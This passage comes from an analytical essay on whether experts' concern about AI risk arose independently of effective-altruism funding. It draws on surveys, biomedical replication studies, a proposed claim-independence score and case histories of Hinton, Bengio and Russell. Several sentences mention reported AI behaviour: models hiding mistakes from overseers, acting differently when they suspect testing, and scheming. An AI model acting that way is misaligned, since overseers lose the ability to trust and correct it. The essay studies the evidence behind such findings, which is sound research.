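Even so, the reply does not make the grantees' agreement independent evidence of the risk. Suppose 100 researchers each study the risk alone. If the danger is real, 60 of them will conclude that it is, and if it isn't, 30 will. A funder then picks ten concerned researchers and makes them prominent. An observer who knows only these ten sees unanimous concern in both cases and learns nothing about whether the danger is real, although all ten are honest and reached their views separately. The observer would learn more from how many of all 100 researchers are concerned, including those nobody funded.

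The funder may still have chosen well, but then the evidence is the funder's judgement, which counts as one opinion. The ten grantees' views would be more informative if the funder had picked them for something other than their conclusion, such as a good record on short-range forecasts. A defender of the grantees' independence could therefore look for sceptics among them, and for applicants the funder rejected even though they were concerned about AI risk.

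### Data that could separate the stories

The stories make different predictions about what happens over time or when someone's funding changes:

| Observation | Influence | Selection | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | tie first, then belief | belief first, then tie | either order |
| A grant ends unexpectedly | concern may fade | concern stays, but output falls | concern changes as it does among similar people who kept their grants |
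| Funded and rejected applicants of similar quality | funded ones become more concerned | equal concern, but funded ones publish more | equal concern |
| A striking new AI result | concern spreads outwards from well-connected people | new ties follow new beliefs | everyone who sees the result reacts at about the same time |

Dated statements of belief are the easiest evidence to gather. If a person expressed concern before a particular collaboration or grant, that tie did not cause the concern, though an earlier conversation or book could have. People tend to hold a belief for some time before stating it publicly, so the first public statement gives only the latest date the belief could have begun.

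A study could also record participants' collaborators, employers and funders before any participant had expressed concern, and then track who became concerned. The hidden trait Shalizi and Thomas describe could still explain the result, which is why a change in funding unrelated to anyone's beliefs is so useful.

When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, its grantees lost funding for reasons unrelated to their opinions about AI. A study could compare them with similar researchers whose money came from elsewhere. If concern about AI risk fell from 80% to 75% among those who lost their grants but rose from 80% to 85% among the others, the estimated effect of losing the money would be a ten-point drop. The professors who had reportedly treated the fund's money as just another grant would be especially informative, because their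 beliefs had not led them to seek it.

The comparison group is essential because ChatGPT came out in the same month and changed what everyone knew about AI. The scandal is harder to account for because it gave grantees a reason to distance themselves from the movement whatever they thought about AI. Some may also have found other funders. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

Funders could run a better study. Applicants who narrowly win a grant and those who narrowly miss one are usually similar, so a funder could survey both groups before the decision and again several years later. Choosing among the borderline applications by lottery would make the comparison fairer. Most applicants to an AI safety fund are probably already concerned about AI risk, so a grant has little room to increase their concern. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals would have suited this design better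 than most, since it invited people who had barely thought about its topics. Applicants would need to answer in confidence, because those hoping for another grant have a reason to sound worried.

### Surveys of belief and exposure

A survey can ask people both what they believe and what they have read or heard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this with AI experts, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

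Many respondents knew little of the AI safety literature. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

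Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. This explanation assumes influence, meaning that reading the literature persuades people. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who work on the most capable systems may both worry more and hear the literature's terms more often.

The correlation is also weak, with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. A handful of people may have produced much of that correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and the published averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven. If seven people, 9% of the sample, scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4, they alone would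 produce a correlation of about −0.17.

The survey also included an experiment. Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked about their beliefs before and after. This removes the problem of selection because readers did not choose their passage. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. Reading a short passage is also a poor test of how years among concerned colleagues might influence someone.

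An hour of argument had a clearer effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, was also the speaker. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

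| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This is evidence that influence can happen, particularly among newcomers. But there was no control group, and people who had just heard Soares may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than people who didn't. This differs from Field's result, perhaps because even the newcomers there were unusually interested in the danger.

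In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 published AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was the same among those who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If concern came only from long contact with the AI safety community, their median should have been lower. But 5% is a round number that people may choose when they have no firm opinion, and the researchers at the centre of the dispute are more alarmed than a 5% estimate suggests.

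Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the survey's backers, who have ties to effective altruism, influenced how it framed the questions. AI Impacts replies that it has little incentive to please anyone because money for such work is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents. The wording of a question does matter. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which only 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk. The two surveys' results can both be true, because a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about misinformation.

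Repeated surveys offer a rough test of shared evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers' answers from 2023 with those from 2022, before ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers expected human-level AI 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the question. Yet their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, as in 2016, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The advances that shortened researchers' timelines apparently did not make the typical researcher more afraid, although they may have alarmed a minority without changing the median.

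None of these surveys followed the same named people for years while recording their reading, colleagues and funders. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would be a good place to start because it already surveys AI experts in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in May and June 2026, the median expert thought that if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 10% chance it will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute could also ask when each expert first took the possibility of such a catastrophe seriously, what prompted it, and whom they knew in the field at the time.

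## Independence measures tested in other sciences

Nobody knows yet whether the researchers who expect a catastrophe from AI are right, so nobody can test whether the more independent ones judge the risk better. In biomedicine, researchers have run this kind of test on thousands of small claims about drugs and genes. Claims supported by separate teams held up better than claims from a single circle of co-authors. The method could also work for narrow claims about how AI models behave, though not yet for forecasts of catastrophe.

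### Drug claims and a robot laboratory

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene in human tissue. They checked these claims against data from LINCS L1000, a separate programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded. They counted a claim as replicated if the LINCS results, combined across cell types, doses and exposure times, showed a change in the same direction. With only two possible directions, a claim would match by chance about half the time.

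The study matched 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles to the robot data. For 30,111 of these claims, the robot data showed no consistent effect across conditions, so the later analysis left them out. Of the other 21,181, 60% replicated. The rate was also about 60% for claims that rested on a single paper, but 72% for claims that several papers supported with little or no opposition.

To find out whether it mattered who wrote the papers, Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims with more than one supporting paper. For each pair of papers behind a claim, they divided the number of authors the two had in common by the number of different authors on both. They did the same for references, and for methods, which a program identified by searching the papers for 3,074 technical terms. The score for each kind of overlap is

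independence = 1 − (sum of the overlaps / number of pairs).

Suppose Papers 1, 2 and 5 from the invented example all support one claim. Papers 1 and 2 share two of their three authors, an overlap of 2/3, and Paper 5 shares none with either. The independence of authors is 1 − (2/3)/3, or 0.78. Each pair of papers shares two of four references, so the independence of references is only 0.5.

They measured centralisation with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every author has written the same number of papers on a claim and rises when a few authors have written most of them. If the same two people wrote every paper together, the coefficient would be 0, wrongly indicating a perfectly decentralised community. The independence score would also be 0, correctly indicating a lack of independence, so the two measures work best together.

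The table shows how the odds of replication differed between the lowest and highest score on each measure, with each measure tested separately.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1–59.3 |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1–9.8 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4–11.5 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

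If the least centralised claims replicated 75% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.36 would mean that the most centralised did so 52% of the time. That difference is large, though smaller than the odds ratio may suggest. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

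Pairs of papers that shared an author disagreed about the direction of a drug's effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for pairs by separate teams. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since a team that repeats its own experiment under the same conditions should get the same result. But it means a second paper that shared an author with the first was very likely to agree with it, whether or not the first was right.

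### What could explain the drug result

People who write together also tend to use the same methods and cite the same papers. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralisation and support in the literature accounted for most of the effect of the three independence scores. The study therefore can't show whether shared authors, shared methods or shared citations caused the effect. This matters for AI risk because co-authorship is the easiest of the three to count but may not be the cause of shared errors.

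In the review letter published with *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, the reviewers asked for wording that did not imply causation, since a third factor might lower reliability. For example, a drug's strong effect might attract many separate teams and also be easy to replicate.

The robot data are also an imperfect check. In *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning*, Lim and Pavlidis (2021) searched the newer version of this resource using the patterns of gene activity that drugs had produced in an earlier version. The search should have ranked the same drug highly, but it did so only 17% of the time. Such random errors would usually hide a difference between communities rather than create one. However, Lim and Pavlidis also found that stronger effects were more reproducible, which makes the strong-drug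 explanation more plausible. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between conditions, but this may have removed only part of the problem.

### Gene claims and collapsing fields

In 2022 Rzhetsky, Evans and Alexander Belikov published a similar test of claims that one gene activates or suppresses another. They used two programs to extract the claims from paper abstracts and again checked them against L1000. Given one claim that had the direction right and one that had it wrong, their model would rank the right one higher about 77% of the time with one program's claims and 74% with the other's.

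The best predictor was the number of claims related to the one in question, perhaps because known related effects limit what a researcher can plausibly conclude. Claims were also more often wrong when one or two communities produced most of the supporting papers, or when those papers shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal and the university made no difference, whereas Danchev and colleagues had found that claims in prominent journals replicated more often.

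*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) tested a network measure on 28,504 biomedical subfields. It mapped researchers by who had worked with whom, then measured how far each subfield's authors were from the people who cited them. A subfield counted as collapsed if its citations fell exceptionally fast over two years, which happened to 4,480 of them. When the distance dropped from one standard deviation above average to one below, the odds of collapse rose by 74%.

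The study's leading example is research by Piero Anversa's group, which claimed that stem cells could regenerate damaged hearts. The work attracted many citations, but mostly from people close to the group, and outsiders could not replicate it. Journals later retracted more than 30 papers. Still, collapse in this study means a loss of attention, which can also happen when fashion or funding moves elsewhere. A similar result for AI safety would be a better predictor of how long the field stays popular than of whether its warnings are true.

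*A cautionary tale from the machine scientist* (2022), a commentary on the gene study, concludes that reported claims need independent tests. The evidence for this conclusion is not very independent. Evans co-wrote the drug, gene and collapse studies, Rzhetsky co-wrote two of them, and the same type of robot experiment checked both the drug and gene claims. Two of the four people who wrote the drug and gene papers worked on both, an author overlap of 0.5. A test by another group, using a different outside check, would add more than a fourth study from this group.

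### One laboratory's claim in 242 papers

Citation patterns can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined the belief that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in a condition called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and sorted the 675 citations among them by whether each supported it.

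The four most authoritative papers with supporting data all came from one laboratory. Data in six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six reported work by separate laboratories on a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

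Greenberg counted every chain of citations supporting the claim and found that 95% ran through four review articles, all by one research group and none containing new data. Some papers proposed hypotheses that later papers cited as fact. Eight of the nine successful grant applications that Greenberg obtained also cited selectively or presented unsupported statements as established.

This case shows that a count of papers can badly overstate the evidence. It does not show that selective citation leads to false beliefs, because Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. Counting laboratories would not have been enough either, because two of the six neglected papers came from the laboratory that had produced the four famous ones. A careful count has to record disagreements between papers by the same people.

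Later studies found similar patterns in other fields. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* reports that five of the six most-cited authors on pools and childhood asthma worked in the same research group. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes surgeons who believed in an operation and cited each other heavily, while a paper that questioned the operation received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that papers on the plastics chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited if they found harm to health. If AI researchers also cite findings of harm more often, their reference lists will make warnings look better supported than reassurance, even where both have good data.

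### How historians recognise independent discovery

Historians have a longer tradition of asking whether people reached the same idea separately. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) called such cases "multiples" and noted that two sociologists had listed about 150 by 1922. The best-known is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. The evidence historians accept is mostly private documents with dates, such as notebooks, letters and diaries. Leibniz's manuscripts, for instance, show him working out his own notation step by step.

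Scientists' own accounts are less reliable. Merton found that priority disputes produced false memories and convenient omissions. By his rule of thumb, a biography that says its subject cared little about being first usually describes a priority dispute a few pages later.

Merton also warned against reading too much into separate discovery. Scientists who have never met respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and some have independently made the same error. Historians also know who made a discovery but seldom how many others worked on the problem and failed. For AI risk, the record omits people who studied the arguments, were not persuaded and never wrote about it.

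Counting how many scientists made a discovery does not show whether they were in contact. Simulations of multiple discovery produced the same pattern of double and triple discoveries whether or not the simulated scientists told each other about their successes and failures. Reference lists can help. One aim of the Science Citation Index, an early database of references, was to expose accidental duplication, and bibliographic coupling often did so by grouping papers that shared references but did not cite each other. Someone would then have to read both papers, and ideally the notebooks behind them, to judge whether the work was independent.

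### Which AI claims have an outside check

The drug study needed thousands of claims, a rule for deciding when each had replicated, and results from outside the community that made the claims. A forecast of human extinction provides none of these, but many of the claims behind such forecasts are narrower. For example, when a paper reports that a model hides its mistakes from its overseers, another group can write its own test to see whether the model does it again.

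Such a test should record more than success or failure. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists four ways a new analysis can change a claim: a reversal, a loss of support, a major qualification or a material change in size. The last is especially relevant here. If the first group saw the behaviour in 40% of trials and the second saw it in 4%, the drug study's rule would count this as a replication because the direction is the same, but few readers would find the two results equally worrying.

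### A score for one finding

A claim-level score would estimate how many separate lines of support a finding has before anyone reruns the experiment. Suppose ten papers support the claim that language models break rules less often when they have a hint that somebody is testing them. The first step is to list the papers and record what they share:

| Paper | Authors | Models tested | Test code | Funder |
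|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | M | first | Foundation X |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | M, N | first | Foundation X |
| C | 3, 4 | M, N | first | Foundation X |
| D | 5, 6 | M | first | science agency |
| E | 7, 8 | P | second | Foundation X |
| F | 8, 9 | P | second | university |
| G | 10, 11 | M | third | science agency |
| H | 11, 12 | M, Q | third | none |
| I | 1, 13 | none (review) | none | Foundation X |
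| J | 14 | none (commentary) | none | none |

Papers I and J contain no new data, so we exclude them, as we would the reviews in Greenberg's study. For each pair of the remaining eight papers, the overlap in each column is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. To simplify the calculation, we assume that every pair of reference lists has an overlap of 0.2.

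The columns should not all count equally, because a bug in shared test code will mislead everyone who uses it, while a shared funder may have had no effect on the experiment. One reasonable set of weights is 0.4 for test code, 0.2 each for models and authors, and 0.1 each for funders and references. Papers A and D have no authors in common, but they share test code and a model, so their overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.02, or 0.62. Papers A and E share only a funder and some references, so their overlap is 0.12.

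If an overlap of at least 0.5 puts two papers in the same line of support, the ten papers reduce to three lines:

- A, B, C and D, which all use the first test;
- E and F, which use the second;
- G and H, which use the third.

The average overlap among the eight papers is 0.24. Using this as the correlation in the formula for the effective number of opinions also gives about 3.0, though nobody has shown that overlap in records equals correlation in errors. Danchev and colleagues' independence score would be less informative on its own because it is an average, which can hide the number of groups. Two sets of five identical papers would score 0.56, while seven identical papers and three unrelated ones would score lower, at 0.53, despite containing four lines of support instead of two.

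The result depends on the weights. Paper D reused Paper A's code and shares a model and a funder with Paper G. If all five records counted equally, D would be as close to G as to A, and the ten papers would reduce to two lines at a cutoff of 0.4 and five at 0.5. With the original weights, both cutoffs give three lines. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore publish the weights and show how changing them affects the result.

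The fact that six papers tested Model M is a weakness if the claim is about language models in general, because the papers may have found a quirk of one product, but not if the claim is only about M. Models with different names can also share training data, or one may have been trained on another's output, so P may be less separate from M than it appears in the table. The list should also include papers that looked for the behaviour and did not find it.

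Ideally, the weights would come from replication results. A group could score a few hundred published findings about model behaviour, then ask teams with no ties to the original papers to repeat each one with new code. If 50% of findings with one line of support replicated and 70% of those with three did, about 90 findings of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experts' opinions would be a poor substitute for these replications. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built to predict how experts would rate scientific claims. The systems predicted the ratings modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

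The papers on AI scheming that Summerfield and colleagues criticised for their overlapping authors would be a good place to start. A high independence score would support only claims about the behaviour it covers. The three lines of research in the example could provide separate evidence that models behave differently under test, but in all three, the conclusion that this will end in catastrophe rests on the same argument from *Superintelligence*.

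## Hinton, Bengio and Russell under each measure

People who believe that concern about AI arose independently of effective altruism usually point to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The three are independent in different ways. Hinton had few visible ties to the movement when he warned publicly about AI in 2023. Bengio had received AI safety money from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Russell raised the concern before the movement existed, but he wrote one of his early public warnings with a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Roytburg and Miller name no individuals, and nobody else appears to have placed the three in a network of the field, so the evidence consists of interviews, essays, grant pages and author lists.

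### Russell: concern first, then the centre

Of the three, Russell has the longest published record of concern. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook. Its last chapter has a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Effective altruism did not get its name until more than 15 years later. The third edition, from 2009, cites MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on how to design a "friendly" AI, so at least one of the two had probably read his work by then.

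In May 2014 Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two months later, so the published book cannot have prompted the article, though his earlier papers could have. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the article listed Bostrom's institute and MIRI among the few places doing serious work on the problem. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark published a set of research priorities with Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who later worked for Open Philanthropy. Russell therefore began co-authoring with members of the existential risk community at about the same time as he began warning the general public.

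The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, describes Russell as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. Russell told the magazine that recent progress had surprised nearly all his contemporaries, citing a four-legged robot that regained its balance after a kick. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. The remark shows a debt to Bostrom, but a critical reader might also say it after looking for a flaw in the argument and finding none.

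Large grants came afterwards. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It already considered him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of, so the grant cannot explain why he was worried. Russell already had about $2.1 million in funding: $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The institute supplied 16% of this. With the new grant, the institute and Open Philanthropy together supplied 77% of the total.

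Russell had not planned to announce such a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 in November 2019 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*) and $11,955,246 in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*), bringing the total to $17.7 million. Russell was concerned about AI risk before the centre existed, but the students who trained there may not have been.

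### Bengio: safety money first, then alarm

Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a four-year, $2.4 million grant to Bengio's institute, now called Mila. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators. Bengio had proposed several safety projects, and the funder found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own. It also hoped his students would talk to others in the AI safety community. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about his plans.

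Companies also funded Bengio. VentureBeat reported that Google was giving $3.37 million to Bengio and seven others associated with the institute, and that IBM, Samsung and Intel had backed him before. Bengio chose not to join Google because he wanted to stay independent. Anyone who attributes his worry about AI to Open Philanthropy's funding also has to explain why corporate funding didn't prevent it.

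Bengio gives the fullest account of his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and understood its argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and continued his work. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In spring 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and began reading more about AI safety.

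Bengio is not independent on the source measure. He openly credits Russell's book with raising his awareness and a talk by Hinton with explaining why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. He also takes a point about caution from Allan Dafoe, who had led a research centre at Bostrom's institute. He does better on the judgement measure, because he read the argument, declined to act on it for about four years, and changed his mind when the evidence changed. Someone who has resisted an argument is unlikely to have accepted it later just because he had encountered it.

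Bengio's next large tie came in June 2025, when he launched the non-profit LawZero to develop AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own. LawZero (2025) lists Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among its donors. The Decoder put the initial funding at nearly $30 million and described many of these backers as part of effective altruism. LawZero reports that a Gates Foundation grant in August brought the total to over $35 million. The donors could hardly have caused a belief that Bengio had published two years earlier, but they now fund much of the work it led him to do.

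### Hinton: an old worry with a new date

In 2015 a reporter from The New Yorker found Hinton talking to Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked whether people could control an AI, he said less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The one exception he mentioned was a baby controlling its mother, with help from biology.

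In January 2017, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) named Hinton, along with Russell and eight others, to show that reputable people were concerned about AI. Hinton was therefore already concerned before his famous reversal. In a May 2023 interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. He had changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people, but his doubts about controlling them were at least eight years old.

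Hinton attributes the switch to the technology. According to an interview in The San Juan Daily Star, it came in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data and he began to think that what happened inside them might be better than what happens in a brain. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes him as saying that the disagreement is about whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. He thinks it does, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees.

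Other parts of Hinton's case resemble Bostrom's. In October 2023, the Ottawa Business Journal reported, Hinton argued that machines smarter than people would create their own subgoals. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*. Hinton may have got the idea from Bostrom, from someone else or from his own work on learning systems. His image of the mother and baby is easier to trace, because it goes back to his own remark in 2015, although he made that remark just after talking to Bostrom. He was still using the image in late 2025, when he told Zhao (2025) that a superintelligent system should care for people as a mother cares for a child.

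Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023, so his main financial tie before he raised the alarm was to a company with a reason to play down the danger. The earliest large gift for his safety work from a funder close to effective altruism appears to be US$700,000 from Good Ventures. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced it nearly three years after he left Google.

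Co-authorship puts Hinton closer to the field. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun published a well-known review of deep learning together in 2015, and in 2016 Bengio wrote a paper on training neural networks with David Krueger, then a student who was active in AI safety. Hinton was therefore two steps from the AI safety community years before 2023. LeCun was equally close through the same papers but rejects the risk, so the path to Krueger cannot explain why he and Hinton disagree.

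### How the verdict changes with the measure and the date

| | Hinton | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent public warning | 2023 | 2023 | 2014 |
| Earlier sign of interest or concern | 2015 remarks on control | 2017 safety proposals | 1995 textbook |
| Co-authors in AI safety before the warning | indirect, through Bengio | Krueger | Tegmark, in the warning itself |
| EA-linked grants found before the warning | none | $1.6 million, shared with colleagues | none |
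| EA-linked grants after the warning | $700,000 | part of LawZero's $35 million | $17.7 million for the centre |
| Main reasons or sources given | large language models | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Russell, Hinton | surprising progress, Bostrom's arguments |

A grant search run in 2026 would link Hinton, Bengio and Russell to Open Philanthropy or to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of its grants, though a search run in 2014 would have linked none of them.

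The date when a researcher's concern began matters most for Bengio. If his concern began in 2023, Open Philanthropy's money came first and might have contributed to it. If it began by 2017, when he proposed the safety projects, the grant looks like a result of his interest. Both dates are defensible, since by 2017 Bengio thought AI safety was worth studying, and by 2023 he thought a catastrophe might be close. Anyone measuring his independence would have to choose which of these beliefs to date before looking at the grants.

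Russell's result depends on whether his concern is dated from a question in a 1995 textbook or a warning in a 2014 newspaper. In 1995 there was no movement for him to be tied to, but by 2014 he was publishing with one of the existential risk community's organisers. The choice of date affects Hinton's result the least, because he had few direct ties in either 2015 or 2023, though he had met Bostrom by 2015.

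Hinton, Bengio and Russell are now also tied to one another as co-authors of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which has 96 authors according to the reference list in Roytburg and Miller. Sharing such a long author list is a weak tie, and the same report ties Hinton just as strongly to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has criticised forecasts of existential risk.

### Warnings older than effective altruism

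In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Wiener's warning followed in 1960, and Wang connects it to the worry that learning machines can exceed their designers' limits. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

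These warnings show that a person can come to fear advanced AI without help from effective altruism. They also gave later researchers a way to reach the same fear independently of the movement. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who knew Good, told The New Yorker that outsiders were studying Good's paper as a "Bible". He said this was one reason he convened a meeting of AI researchers in California in 2009 to discuss what success in AI might mean. Even this influence was not entirely separate from the movement, because some attendees thought the urgency behind the meeting came from transhumanists, the circle in which Bostrom had begun.

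But sharing an old source does not make people independent of one another. Bostrom's book and Russell's 2014 article both use Good's idea of a machine that improves itself. In a causal diagram, the arrows run Good → Bostrom → effective altruism and Good → Russell → Bengio. The second chain would exist without effective altruism, but a mistake in Good's reasoning may pass down both chains. Most of the researchers at the 2009 meeting doubted the idea because it assumed answers to open questions, such as whether a machine's intelligence could keep climbing. If a step in an argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, nobody should be more than 70% confident in the argument, however many people accept it.

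The early writers were not independent of one another either. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and Turing had Butler.

Hinton's argument about hardware depends less on Good. As Bengio summarises it, people pass on knowledge at about 39 bits per second in speech, while digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster, so they would surpass people even if they learned by the same principles as a brain. This could be true even if no machine redesigned itself, so Hinton adds something that Russell and Bostrom had not. His argument is a reason to think machines might become more capable than people, but not that they would be hostile or hard to control.

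### What their own accounts can show

The three researchers' own accounts contain information that no network could, such as that Bengio spent the first weeks after ChatGPT's release looking for its mistakes, and that his research on reasoning led him to think the remaining gap might soon close. Older documents support some of what they say. Hinton's forecast of 2070, for example, was in print long before he changed his mind.

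Hinton and Bengio also had something to lose. Hinton gave up his job at Google, partly because of his age, according to Brown. Bengio writes that it is painful to accept that one's life's work may be destructive. People seldom say such things unless they believe them, so this is good evidence that both men were sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right. Their incentives have also changed, because warning about AI now brings them attention and funding.

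Memory is less reliable than a dated document, and Bengio's accounts differ in emphasis. In the 2023 essay, he says that evidence from ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind over several months. TIME, which interviewed him that August, reported a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, whereas the essay says he began by looking for its failures. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love made him change course. All of this may be true, since a person can be persuaded by evidence and then act out of love. But a researcher who read only the 2025 talk would record a different cause from one who read only the essay.

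Commenters on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum discussion of the 2017 grant, described other influences on Bengio. One recalled that he had been dismissive of the issue three years earlier, and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another wrote that Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at MILA, had played a significant role. A third said Krueger was working with 80,000 Hours, the EA careers charity, to help people enter the field. If they were right, effective altruism had reached Bengio through one of his students by 2017.

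Bengio's essay does not mention the conference and thanks Krueger only in the acknowledgements. The comments are hearsay from people who were pleased about the grant, but they date from close to the events, while Bengio wrote six years later. Emails, the conference programme or the 2017 grant proposal might settle this.

People can also be honestly wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. A scientist may likewise credit a new result for a change of mind and overlook the colleague who had made that result seem important. Bengio accepts that cognitive biases probably still affect his own thinking.

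Older records can confirm or refute a narrow claim such as "I thought AI was decades away until 2022", but not a broad one such as "Nobody influenced me", which none of the three appears to have made.

### Three famous people are not a sample

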